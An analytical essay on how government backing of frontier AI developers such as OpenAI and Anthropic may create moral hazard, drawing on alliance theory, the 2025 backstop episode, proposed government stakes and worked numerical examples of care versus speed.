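# State backing, moral hazard and risk-taking by frontier AI developers

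## Background: states, AI developers and the theory of alliances

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Governments are giving them more state backing, which means anything a government does to raise a developer's gains or bear part of its losses, from defence contracts to relief from regulation. A government that gives such backing is the developer's patron. A developer may take less care if its patron will not let it fail. Economists call this moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone else will bear part of the loss. Scholars of international relations have studied a similar problem between states, since a country with a powerful ally may run risks that it would avoid alone. Their theory also covers what a patron has to fear from the partner it protects.

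On 17 October 2025 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, whether the federal government would end up insuring AI companies as it insures nuclear power plants. Altman replied, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, that once something becomes big enough the government is "kind of the insurer of last resort", though he did not want it writing OpenAI's insurance policies. Less than three weeks later OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might "backstop" the company's data-centre investments. A backstop is a promise, open or implied, that the government will pay if a firm cannot. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, answered that there would be "no federal bailout for AI", according to Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman distances OpenAI from data center bailout talk* (2025).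 Within hours Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn't Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025).

In a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website (2025), Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out that OpenAI had lost $13.5 billion in the first half of the year. She suggested that the company might be deliberately entangling itself with the government and the wider economy so that officials would have to step in. Adam Schiff, another Democratic senator, warned in *No AI company is too big to fail* (2026) that investors in AI may be counting on a rescue like that of 2008, and urged Congress to rule one out.

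Developers and their lenders act on what they expect the government to do, even if officials have ruled out a rescue. Moral hazard that comes from expecting a government rescue, rather than from an insurance contract, is called charity hazard. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists it among the factors that can lead a frontier developer to take too little care.

### Financial risk and safety risk

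Cowen and Altman were partly discussing different risks. Cowen had asked about nuclear insurance, which pays for accidents, and Altman answered by talking about financial crises. Financial risk is the chance that a developer cannot pay its debts or earn back its investment. Safety risk is the chance that its models cause serious harm through accident, misuse or loss of control. A developer can go bankrupt without its models hurting anyone, and a very profitable one can release a model that helps a criminal build a weapon.

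Most of the political argument concerns money. Schiff writes at length about opaque debt, special-purpose vehicles and the nearly $1 trillion he expects companies to invest in AI in 2026. He mentions harm by AI agents only once, in an aside, as another liability that could ruin an investment.

A promise to cover debts does not help the victims of an accident, and even a promise to compensate victims has limits. Nuclear operators, for example, are liable only up to a cap. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) treats nuclear power as the closest parallel to frontier AI and points out that capping liability does not reduce the danger. Victims bear any loss above the cap. Lawyers call a firm judgment-proof when it cannot pay for all the harm it may cause and so has no reason to fear the part it cannot pay. According to *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), governments are also judgment-proof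 when the harm threatens human survival. A government able to repay a developer's creditors still could not compensate for a catastrophe on that scale.

The two kinds of risk affect each other, but the direction is not obvious. Trout lists financial distress among the conditions that distort how much care a firm takes, so rescuing a desperate developer from insolvency could in principle make it more cautious. Franchise value, the future profit that a firm forfeits if it fails or disgraces itself, also gives it a reason to take care. State backing strengthens this motive if it raises the developer's future profits, but weakens it if it protects those profits even after a disgrace. Evidence that guarantees lead companies to borrow too much is therefore weak evidence that guarantees lead AI developers to test their models too little.

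### The race

The United States and China are racing for the lead in AI, which gives their governments a reason to back AI developers that they do not have for most companies. The developers also race one another for customers and technical leadership. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Miles Brundage and Sarah Kreps disagree about how dangerous this is. Brundage argues that fierce rivalry gives companies and countries an incentive to cut corners on safety and security, and that the commercial sector already shows this. Kreps worries more about a long period in which neither government knows what the other's systems can do, and thinks a faster and more open race might be more stable. Her argument is mostly about miscalculation between states. Brundage's applies more directly to how carefully a company behaves, and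 it is hard to dispute that a developer in a race has a motive to hurry whether or not a government backs it.

Rivalry with China also turns developers into national champions, firms that a government favours because it treats their success as a national interest. The developers encourage this. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a submission in which OpenAI argued that AI laws passed by individual American states could hurt the country's competitiveness and undermine its national security. Google asked for federal law to override such laws where they affect frontier models.

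The ties remain fairly loose. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes an America in which companies, more than the government, have the motivation and ability to build powerful AI, and the defence department buys from them. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have all received defence awards with a ceiling of $200 million. But a rival government may see an alliance between Washington and a developer before either has agreed to one. The same paper cites research showing that Chinese military researchers responded to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that surpassed human players at the board game Go, by treating the private firm's abilities as an extension of American state power.

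### Snyder's alliance security dilemma

The classic security dilemma arises between adversaries. One state arms itself for defence, its neighbour cannot be sure of the motive and arms in turn, and both end up poorer and no safer. *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, by the political scientist Glenn Snyder (1984), describes a related problem between allies. Each ally must decide how firmly to support the other, and two fears, abandonment and entrapment, pull the decision in opposite directions. Snyder credits these terms to an earlier book by Michael Mandelbaum.

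Entrapment happens when a partner's dispute draws a patron into a fight that serves the partner's interest but not the patron's. Abandonment happens when one partner withdraws while the other depends on it. Emboldenment happens when a patron's promise of protection leads a partner to take risks or start disputes that it would otherwise avoid.

*High, Dry and Allied* (Rubin, 2026) explains why reducing a state's fear of being dragged into an ally's war increases its fear of losing that ally, and vice versa. If the state keeps its distance from the ally's plans, the ally begins to doubt that help would come and may look for a more dependable protector. If the state instead offers unconditional support, the ally's confidence in that help emboldens it to start the war that the state wanted to avoid.

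Snyder observes that a state has more bargaining power over its ally when its commitment is weak and ambiguous, but more leverage over its opponent when the commitment is firm and explicit. The state has to use a single public promise for both purposes.

The 1951 defence treaty between the United States and the Philippines shows how the two sides of an unequal alliance weigh these fears. Philip Leppo's *Crafting Commitment* recounts that the American government was wary of the Philippines' domestic instability and wanted a simple treaty with vague, conditional promises. The Philippine government could not defend itself and wanted precise promises, like those Australia and New Zealand had obtained. It was by far the weaker party, but by dropping its demand for larger reparations from Japan, it got a firmer commitment than the United States had first wanted to give, though not the one it had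 hoped for.

Vagueness can also be dangerous. In July 1914 the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, would neither promise Germany neutrality nor guarantee support to France and Russia. According to *Understanding the Design of Security Commitments*, many scholars think this failed to prevent an avoidable war and may have led governments on both sides to misread Britain's intentions.

Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2013), in *Inducing Deterrence through Moral Hazard in Alliance Contracts*, compare a country with an ally to an insured motorist who drives less carefully, and build a small model of the effect. A challenger threatens a country and demands a share *x* of something worth 1. If the country gives way, it keeps 1 − *x*. If it fights, it loses everything with probability *p* and bears a cost of war *c*, so its expected payoff is 1 − *p* − *c*. It therefore fights when *c* is less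 than *x* − *p*. If an ally promises aid worth *a* in the event of war, the country fights when *c* is less than *x* − *p* + *a*. For example, with a demand of 0.6 and a 0.5 probability of defeat, a country without an ally fights only if *c* is less than 0.1. Aid worth 0.2 raises that limit to 0.3.

That is emboldenment in its simplest form, and it need not end in war. The challenger can make the same calculation and may decide not to make a threat. Benson and colleagues show that under some conditions the extra aggressiveness is what keeps the peace. Scholars also disagree about how often entrapment happens. McCallion (2024), in *Grand strategy*, notes that Michael Beckley considers such cases rare, while Jennifer Lind replies that Beckley's definition excludes most of them.

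### From allies to developers

Much of the dilemma also applies when the strong ally is a government and the weak one is an AI developer. A government that firmly promises to support a developer gives it less reason to look for other patrons, but also less reason to take care or to back down in a dispute with a foreign regulator. A vaguer promise leaves the developer more cautious, but the developer may then take its data centres, staff or services to a government that offers more.

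Either side can abandon the other. A government can cancel a contract that a developer relies on, and a developer can refuse to supply a government whose plans depend on its models. Entrapment is mainly a risk for the patron, which might be drawn into a trade dispute because a developer broke another country's rules. Altman gave a hint of how this could begin in his Conversations with Tyler interview. When Cowen raised OpenAI's talks with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, Altman spoke of a possible kind of foreign data centre "built like a US embassy or US military base". Washington would find it hard to stay out of a dispute over such a building.

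The government's dependence on AI developers also seems to resemble a stronger ally's dependence on a weaker one, which Snyder argued is less direct but more indirect. During the Cold War, the United States did not need Western Europe's armies to survive, but it had a strategic interest in keeping Soviet power out of Western Europe. The American government could probably manage without any single developer, but it would still have a strong interest in preventing that developer's researchers and models from ending up working for China. This gives a developer more bargaining power than its size would suggest, much as the Philippines had more bargaining power than its army would suggest.

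### Where the comparison fails

Allies in Snyder's theory are sovereign, so no court can make them keep their word, and a patron restrains a reckless ally chiefly by threatening to withhold help. A government has much stronger tools against a company on its own soil, which it can regulate, ban or seize. Stan (2026), in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports an interview in which President Trump floated buying into the two companies and threatened penalties for rogue AI agents. A patron with that much power can insist on conditional backing, meaning support that it reduces or withdraws if the developer fails to meet stated terms. It is much less certain that officials would punish a company they regard as a national champion.

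A developer also has no territory that an ally could promise to defend. Military alliances can specify what triggers the promise and what help it includes, and some do so in detail. In a treaty of 1656 that Benson and colleagues cite, Brandenburg promised France 2,400 men and 600 horses if an enemy attacked. An implied backstop for an AI company has no such terms, so nobody can say in advance which event would activate it or how much it would pay. When a company fails, its models and many of its staff can pass to a new owner, so a government could preserve the technology while the shareholders lose everything. Moral hazard depends on whether a rescue would protect the shareholders or only the technology. Executives and investors who expect to lose their stakes in a rescue have much less reason to take risks in the hope of one.

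The largest difference between allies and AI developers is who gets hurt. An ally that provokes a war suffers in it. Austria-Hungary, for example, did not survive the First World War. When a frontier model causes a disaster, most of the harm may fall on people who have no connection with the developer, and the developer's owners can lose no more than they invested. The peacekeeping effect in Benson's model does not help with accidents either, because a foreign government may drop a complaint against a developer that has a powerful patron, but the patron cannot deter a software failure.

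Some carelessness would remain even if every government withdrew its support. Trout finds that competition, overconfident founders and the high cost of safety research already distort how much care frontier developers take. Any effect of state backing adds to these and is hard to separate from them. Leppo faced a similar problem in studying treaties since the Second World War. Deeper alliances were associated with more conflict, which could mean that strong commitments embolden allies or that states expecting a fight sign stronger commitments. Governments may likewise choose to back the developers that were already taking the biggest risks.

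## State backing: what governments give and which losses it covers

How backing affects a developer's care depends partly on what the government gives. A defence contract pays for working models and is worth nothing to a company that has stopped making them. A loan guarantee pays out only after the borrower fails. A limit on liability costs the treasury nothing, because it leaves the cost of an accident with the victims. The forms of backing differ in who would pay if the developer went bankrupt and who would pay if one of its models hurt someone.

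### National champions and ordinary firms

An ordinary government contractor delivers what its contract specifies, and if it fails, the government hires a competitor. A regulated utility, such as an electricity company, usually gets a protected territory and in return accepts limits on its prices and a duty to serve everyone there. The treasury receives a state-owned firm's profits and bears its losses. A national champion keeps its profits, sets its own prices and owes the public no particular service, but officials favour it in ways that no contract requires.

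In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, the policy writer Anton Leicht gives the example of the British East India Company, which was failing in the 1770s because of mismanagement in Bengal and growing obligations in London. Britain supported it with subsidies and protective laws because its collapse would have deprived the empire of much of its capacity for trade and administration.

The categories overlap. A contractor becomes a champion only if officials would make a special effort to keep it in business or ahead of its competitors. Whether they would is hard to know before a crisis, and no frontier developer has had one yet.

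### Contracts, foreign sales and sites for data centres

In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon made awards to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI worth up to $200 million each, with no commitment to spend that much. The full $200 million would have covered about 1.5% of what OpenAI lost in the first half of that year. Civil agencies pay even less. In August 2025 OpenAI agreed to supply ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year, which makes sense only as a way to win users and later contracts.

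Such contracts raise a developer's reward and cover neither kind of loss. They can also end abruptly. In February 2026, Trump ordered the government to stop working with Anthropic (Ma, 2026, in Fortune). However, a 1958 law allows the Pentagon to indemnify a contractor against unusually hazardous risks, so the government pays the resulting claims. A defence contract with an indemnity clause of this kind would cover safety losses, whatever the contract's price.

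Diplomatic help with foreign sales also mainly raises the reward. During Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a five-gigawatt AI campus, and a week later OpenAI and its partners announced a one-gigawatt data centre there. The project needed American approval to export the chips. Governments can also close foreign markets to developers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's most advanced models over concerns about their safeguards and later lifted them, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*. Diplomatic help protects a developer against loss when the government fights its trade disputes and spares it a fine.

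Data centres need land, electricity and permits. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four federal sites for them, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina. States compete for them with tax relief. Virginia's legislative auditors put the value of its sales-tax exemption for data centres at $928 million in fiscal year 2023. Leicht thinks that without this kind of help, the country's permitting, power grid and courts would hold American developers back, and AI progress would slow or move elsewhere. These measures lower the cost of building, so a developer has less to lose if its data centre stands empty, but they do not compensate it for that loss.

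### Shares, loans, guarantees and tax credits

The money a government pays for shares does cover financial losses. In August 2025 the American government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, most of it grants that Congress had already funded and Intel had not yet received. If Intel fails, the government would be repaid only after every lender. Stan reports Trump's estimate that the stake has since made the government about $60 billion. In May 2026 Fortune reported more such deals, with $2 billion in grants going to nine quantum-computing companies in return for equity.

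When a government makes a loan, the public bears the loss if the borrower cannot repay. In November 2025, the US Energy Department lent the power company Constellation $1 billion to restart a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Microsoft has agreed to buy the reactor's electricity for 20 years, so the loan helps an AI company only indirectly, by protecting its supplier.

A guarantee costs the government nothing at first, which makes it politically easier to give, but it can be worth a lot to the borrower. Suppose a lender thinks a developer has a 10% chance of defaulting on a one-year loan of $100, and expects to recover $40 if it does. Ignoring the ordinary interest on a safe loan, the lender will require a promised repayment of *X*, where 0.9*X* + 0.1 × 40 = 100. That gives *X* = $106.67, so the developer pays $6.67 to cover the risk of default. A full government guarantee would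 remove that charge. The developer would save about $667 million a year on $10 billion of debt, and the government would take on the expected loss.

Tax credits are also a form of insurance, though a less obvious one. The federal credit for chip factories refunds 35% of the investment. A company that spends $10 billion gets $3.5 billion back whether or not the factory ever makes a profit, so the most it can lose is $6.5 billion. The credit therefore raises the reward for success and covers about a third of the loss from total failure. Quartz reported in November 2025 that OpenAI had sought both loan guarantees and access to federal tax credits in a 27 October letter to the White House.

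These instruments cover only financial losses, but they can affect safety because a developer with cheaper funding can train larger models sooner or spend more on testing them.

### Limits on liability and on state laws

Limiting a developer's liability is the most straightforward way to cover its safety losses. The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from some civil suits when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products. To qualify, a developer would have to publish technical information about its models, and it would get no protection for recklessness.

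In 2026 OpenAI supported a broader bill in Illinois, SB 3444. It would exempt a frontier developer from liability for a disaster that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion of property damage, provided the developer had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Nuclear liability caps leave the operator responsible for damage up to the cap, whereas the Illinois bill would remove all liability for the largest disasters if the developer met those conditions. Neither bill sets aside public money for victims, so they would bear the losses that developers were excused from paying.

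Federal limits on state AI laws protect developers less directly. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a proposed ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some states' share of a $42 billion broadband programme. Blocking a state's testing or reporting rules saves developers money and may remove a precaution, but it does not by itself stop an injured person from suing under ordinary negligence law. Federal limits therefore cover safety losses only if the blocked law gave victims a claim.

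### The backstop episode

The remaining form of backing is an expectation of rescue that is not written into any statute or contract. It became a public issue on 5 November 2025, nine days after OpenAI's letter to the White House, when Sarah Friar suggested a government backstop in an interview with the Wall Street Journal. The backstop would have helped OpenAI borrow to finance its ambitions. OpenAI was then worth $500 billion and, by Quartz's count, had signed $1.1 trillion in agreements with chipmakers and cloud companies. Friar withdrew the suggestion in less than a day.

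David Sacks refused in his reply, writing that the country had at least five major frontier developers: "If one fails, others will take its place."

The question of state backing remained open in Congress after Sacks's refusal and Altman's denial. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez told a hearing later that month that the government should not entertain a bailout if the bubble burst. Senator Ron Wyden was more open to one, but told Quartz that vigorous oversight would have to come first. Elizabeth Warren's letter to the White House cited the guarantees and tax credits OpenAI had requested before Friar's remark, so her suspicions did not rest on that remark alone.

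Leicht doubts that Friar was testing how far OpenAI could go, because the remark hurt the company. Critics began to treat even OpenAI's unrelated proposals, such as wider tax credits for the AI supply chain, as requests for a bailout. A tax credit open to every company is different from a promise to pay OpenAI's debts. But OpenAI had also asked for loan guarantees, which oblige the government to pay when a borrower fails.

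Sacks's argument works best if developers fail separately. If each of five companies had an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance of losing all five would be 1 in 100,000. Adding a 5% chance of a market crash that made all five fail would raise that to at least 1 in 20. The five companies rely on many of the same investors, chipmakers and cloud providers, so the assumption of independence is doubtful. Google has a profitable business outside AI and would probably survive a crash that ruined a start-up, which helps Sacks's case.

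### Why it pays to seem too big to fail

A company is too big to fail when its collapse would hurt so many others that a government would rather rescue it than let it close. The phrase is most familiar from banking, where one bank's failure can spread to others through unpaid debts and frightened depositors. A frontier developer has no depositors, but Leicht describes three other things that could make its failure seem intolerable: the stock market's dependence on enthusiasm for AI, the deals that give other companies and foreign governments an interest in the developer's survival, and the growing value of AI as an economic input and strategic resource. Quartz cites a JP Morgan estimate that technology companies' spending on data centres and equipment helped American GDP grow by 1.1%.

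Leicht's main argument is that OpenAI gains from this impression even if no rescue ever comes. Officials who fear a crash, or fear having to pay for one, will hesitate to withdraw the permits, exemptions and other favours that developers rely on. Nervous investors and foreign partners will also be more willing to sign deals with a company that the government seems unlikely to abandon.

If the lender in the loan example sees a 50% chance that the government would repay the debt in full after a default, the repayment it requires falls from $106.67 to about $103.16. The developer then pays less than half as much extra interest for its default risk, which saves it about $350 million a year on $10 billion of debt. It keeps those savings even if the lender is wrong about the government, because the lender loses money from the mistake only if the developer defaults. Leicht offers no evidence that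 lenders actually cut their rates for this reason, so the size of the actual effect is unknown.

This also explains why Sacks's answer hurt OpenAI. A vague hope of government help was useful to the company, and Friar's remark provoked the White House into ruling out a rescue. Leicht thinks this made a bailout less likely, and doubts for three reasons that one was ever realistic.

Leicht argues that governments rescue large firms for the jobs or strategic value they provide, and that a high share price is not enough. The carmakers rescued in 2008 and 2009 employed many people in Michigan, an electorally important state, whereas OpenAI employs comparatively few, mostly in California, where presidential elections are seldom close. Lockheed, the aircraft maker that Congress rescued in 1971, was critical to the military. OpenAI might claim to be critical too, but a developer that needed a bailout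 would probably have missed its own forecasts, and officials would then wonder whether AI was as important as the developer had claimed.

Much of the planned spending is on data centres not yet built and chips not yet shipped. Existing data centres are easier to convert to another use than a car factory is. Other companies could take them over and hire the staff, although Leicht accepts that much of their value would be lost.

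Finally, AI companies are unpopular, and rescuing one would be too. Leicht expected both left-wing populists and Republicans such as Josh Hawley and Ron DeSantis to punish a White House that tried.

The argument about assets seems the strongest, because it leaves room for a rescue of the technology alone. The strategic argument is weaker than it looks, because it assumes that a developer would fail in a general collapse of confidence in AI. If a developer failed because of fraud, a lawsuit or a poor financing decision while its models remained among the best in the world, officials would have no reason to doubt the models' value. The unpopularity of a bailout might deter a government from paying OpenAI directly, but it could help the company with much less publicity through emergency loans to data-centre owners or large advance purchases of computing power.

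### Government stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI

On 5 June 2026, seven months after Sacks ruled out a bailout, Trump told reporters that the government might take shares in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Trump said this would make the public partners in a revolution. Lichtenberg (2026), in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*, attributed the remarks partly to growing hostility to AI among the president's supporters. The purpose of the stakes was to share out gains. Chen (2026), in *US officials explore an AI dividend for American households*, reported the same day that senior officials were considering using the proceeds to benefit the public.

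President Trump was considering a public stake in OpenAI, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, to hold nearly half of each American AI company. The legal mechanism for either plan was unclear, according to *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026).

In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government a 5% stake. The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Trump administration deny discussing a government stake* puts the stake's value at about $42.6 billion, based on OpenAI's $852 billion valuation in March. OpenAI would donate the shares to a public wealth fund modelled loosely on Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil money. The denial that Anthropic had discussed a government stake came from an unnamed source, and Anthropic declined to comment.

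Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used similar language, but he meant that the government and the public should have a say in how companies build AI. In remarks on 13 September that the journalist Aaron Rupar (2026) posted, he called it "very strange" that a private company was building this technology and said that the government and the public needed "to have a stake". He went on, "And that's why we've supported regulation." Bolt (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Says He's 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies*, likewise describes him as preferring joint governance to control by the government alone.

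In a TIME interview on 1 October, Trump ruled out nationalising OpenAI and Anthropic, but said only "I might" about the government buying shares in them, as it had in Intel. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, thinks the law would allow nationalisation.

Anthropic announced its own plan on 18 October in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), which commits 5% of the company's shares to a new fund, subject to stockholder approval. The board may add another 2% for every 50% that the company's value rises above a set baseline. At the $1.4 trillion valuation that Anthropic was seeking for its stock-market listing, the initial 5% would be worth $70 billion. But the fund is a wholly owned subsidiary of Anthropic, and the government gets no shares. The fund might make large donations to charities or pay money directly to particular groups.

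Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, urged Anthropic to give shares to the public and then pledged SpaceX stock to every American child. Anthropic did not say whether it would distribute its shares to Americans (Sorace, Nitzberg and Kazin, 2026, *Anthropic silent on whether it will distribute shares to Americans*).

A donated stake is an unusual form of backing because OpenAI would receive no money for it, whereas Intel was paid for its shares. The gift would therefore not help OpenAI survive a loss, but it would give the government a financial interest in the company's value. Suppose a new safety rule reduced that value by 10%, or about $85 billion. A public fund with 5% of the shares would lose $4.3 billion, and one with half of them would lose $42.6 billion, so officials would have a financial reason to hesitate before imposing the rule. They would also have a reason to prevent a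 disaster that could destroy the company's value, and a large shareholder with votes could demand that the company take more care. It is uncertain which motive would prevail, but if the fund paid households a regular dividend, the cost of regulation would be much more visible than the accidents it prevented.

Household dividends would also undermine one of Leicht's reasons for doubting a rescue, which is that saving OpenAI for its investors would be unpopular. A rescue might not be unpopular if the company's shares paid every family a yearly sum. The 5% offer could therefore strengthen the expectation of a rescue even if the government promised nothing.

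### One developer or a whole industry

Leicht accepts government help for AI in general but objects to making the public bear the risks of OpenAI's business. The difference matters for moral hazard. Permits and tax credits open to all developers make the industry more profitable, but a badly run company can still lose customers to a better one. A guarantee for a single company protects its owners from that competition. Even general support is uneven, since a tax credit proportional to spending gives more to companies that build more.

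The distinction also becomes harder to maintain as one company grows. Leicht thinks OpenAI has become nearly synonymous with AI, and that the rest of the industry might not survive its failure because so many deals and so much investor confidence depend on it. Officials might then rescue OpenAI even if they cared only about the industry.

In France the distinction has almost disappeared, because Mistral is the only French company near the frontier of general AI models. In February 2025 President Emmanuel Macron told people on television to download Mistral's chatbot instead of ChatGPT. The state investment bank Bpifrance joined Mistral's €1.7 billion funding round that September, which valued the company at €11.7 billion, and in January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced an agreement to use its models. Sacks could say that other American companies would replace a failed developer, but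 a French minister could not say the same of Mistral without accepting a foreign replacement. Mistral's investors therefore have better grounds than OpenAI's for expecting help, even though much less money is involved.

China backs many developers, and much of the money comes from local governments competing with one another. In March 2025 state-backed investors from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu put at least 1.8 billion yuan (about $250 million) into the Beijing developer Zhipu. A national AI fund of 60 billion yuan had opened that January. Later in 2025 several provinces offered to cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips, which helped both developers and chipmakers. Because so many companies receive support, the central government can let one fail without losing the industry, but a city that has invested heavily in that company may be less willing to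 let it fail.

In August 2025 the South Korean government chose five teams to develop national AI models, with about 530 billion won ($390 million) in support, and planned to judge them every six months until two remained. It eliminated two teams in January 2026, including one led by Naver, the country's largest internet company.

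## Moral hazard: when protection makes a developer less careful

Before releasing a model, a developer can spend another month testing it or start selling it at once. Selling at once brings in money sooner but makes an accident more likely. If the government would pay part of the cost of an accident, the extra month of testing saves the developer less money, so the developer has less reason to do it. The claim that state backing makes developers careless rests on five premises:

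1. Without backing, a developer would bear the losses from its own accidents.
2. Backing covers some of those losses.
3. The developer expects the cover to hold when an accident happens.
4. The people who decide how much care to take respond to that expectation.
5. Nothing else about the backing offsets the effect.

If any of these is false for a particular developer, moral hazard does not explain its carelessness.

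### A worked example

In this example with illustrative numbers, a developer is competing for a prize worth 100. If it works carefully, it has a 40% chance of winning and a 1% chance of causing an accident. If it works fast, the chances are 50% and 6%. An accident costs the developer 250. On average, careful work is worth 0.40 × 100 − 0.01 × 250 = 37.5 and fast work is worth 0.50 × 100 − 0.06 × 250 = 35, so the developer works carefully.

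If the state promises to pay half the cost of any accident, the developer's loss from an accident falls to 125. Careful work is then worth 38.75 to the developer and fast work 42.5, so the developer works fast. The state can expect to pay 0.06 × 125 = 7.5. Together, the developer and the state get 35, which is 2.5 less than the developer got by working carefully without the promise.

To find the general condition, let *V* be the value of the prize, *L* the loss from an accident and *s* the share of that loss that the state covers. Working fast raises the chance of winning by Δ*p* and the chance of an accident by Δ*a*. Fast work pays better when

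Δ*p* × *V* > Δ*a* × (1 − *s*) × *L*.

In the example, the left side is 0.10 × 100 = 10, and the right side is 0.05 × (1 − *s*) × 250 = 12.5 × (1 − *s*). The developer switches to fast work once *s* passes 20%. It works carefully only if an accident would cost it more than 200.

In this example, cover below 20% does no harm, but only because the developer can choose between just two ways of working. A real developer can cut its testing a little at a time, so even a small amount of cover could have some effect.

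### What a developer has to lose

Developers bear some accident losses today, partly because private insurers have not taken them over. According to Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, insurance brokers generally expect existing policies to pay for the AI accidents seen so far, such as chatbots that invent facts or copy protected text. The same policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Trout adds that OpenAI and Anthropic cannot buy enough cover even for the multibillion-dollar lawsuits they already face. If a disaster happened tomorrow, the developer would be the first to pay.

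A developer would have to pay for the harm it caused only if someone sued and won. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a bribery scandal. The claim never went ahead, but it would have raised questions about which country's courts should hear it and whose law applied. A developer has no financial reason to avoid harm that no court will make it pay for, whether or not a state backs it.

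A developer may also be careless because it is too poor to pay for all the harm it might cause. Such a developer is called judgment-proof. Suppose the developer in the example has only 150 to lose. If a court orders it to pay 250, it pays 150 and goes bankrupt. Careful work is then worth 40 − 1.5 = 38.5 and fast work 50 − 9 = 41, so it works fast even without state backing. A state promise to cover half the loss would not change its choice, and neither would withdrawing that promise. Trout cites studies of environmental damage that found strong evidence of this effect.

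However, safety is cheaper for a firm close to bankruptcy, because part of the money it spends on safety would otherwise go to its victims. The legal scholar Steven Shavell, whom Trout quotes, accepts this but notes that it matters less when accidents are unlikely. This effect therefore offers little reassurance about rare catastrophes.

Trout examined whether frontier developers are judgment-proof by asking if they could pay a $20 billion court judgment, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay it. In 2025 many of the start-ups probably could not, and OpenAI's ability to pay depended on whether its investors would put in more money or be scared off.

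Those company finances are now out of date. The sum is about 2.3% of OpenAI's March 2026 valuation and 1.4% of the value Anthropic was seeking in its stock-market listing. But neither company could turn its valuation into cash. Each would have to raise the money from investors, and an accident that led to such a judgment might drive them away.

The answer also depends on the size of the disaster. Trout's 2026 article estimates that the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack cost roughly $10 billion worldwide, and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States alone roughly $16 trillion. The largest developers could probably survive paying for a disaster the size of NotPetya. The pandemic cost more than eleven times what Anthropic hoped to be worth. So the premise that developers bear their own accident losses is reasonable for the richest developers up to tens of billions of dollars, but false for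 the worst cases.

### Which accident losses the state would cover

Most of the backing that developers receive raises their rewards or covers financial losses. Limits on liability do cover accidents, but the government has publicly refused to go further. In September 2026, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent rejected the idea that the government should be a "liability shield" for AI companies and told them, "We cannot absolve you of responsibility" (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*).

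A government that refuses to pay a developer's legal bills can still help in other ways. Trout points out that charity hazard does not require a bailout. The government might send emergency teams to contain the damage, give money to victims, or offer the developer cheap loans and new contracts so that a critical industry recovers faster.

A company may have to repay such help. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig blew up in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, the companies responsible relied on the government's emergency services and funds. Trout looked at the case only briefly, but found that the charity involved seemed quite limited, since the government may have recovered its money. If the government pays victims promptly and then bills the developer, the victims are protected, and moral hazard arises only from the part of the bill that the government never collects.

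How careful a developer is also depends on which part of the loss the state covers. In the example, if the developer pays the first 210 of a 250 loss and the state pays the other 40, the developer still stands to lose more than 200 and works carefully. If the state pays the first 100 instead, the developer loses only 150 and works fast. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) proposes the safer order for AI catastrophes. Private companies would bear the first layers of loss and the government would cover only the excess, an arrangement modelled on American nuclear insurance.

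The same reasoning applies to a judgment-proof developer. If a company worth 210 causes harm of 1,000, and the state pays the 790 that the company cannot, the owners still lose everything they had in the company. The payment helps the victims without changing the developer's incentives. Public compensation is therefore much less likely to make a developer careless than a rescue that keeps the company in its owners' hands.

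### Whether developers can expect a rescue

Trout's account of charity hazard explains why a developer might count on help that nobody has promised. Governments cannot credibly promise to let a critical industry collapse or to leave the victims of a major disaster without relief. They also often don't charge for this protection, so a company can take more risks without paying a higher premium.

One recent precedent for state backing followed the attacks of 11 September 2001, which cost insurers $32.5 billion. Insurers quickly limited their terrorism cover or stopped selling it. Banks often require such cover before they lend, so major construction projects stopped. The government had to provide subsidised insurance, as Trout's 2026 article recounts.

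Trout thinks at least two conditions must hold for charity hazard to arise in frontier AI. A catastrophe must be large enough to trigger an emergency government response. Officials must also see the industry as so important to the economy or national security that they would be willing, or forced, to prop it up.

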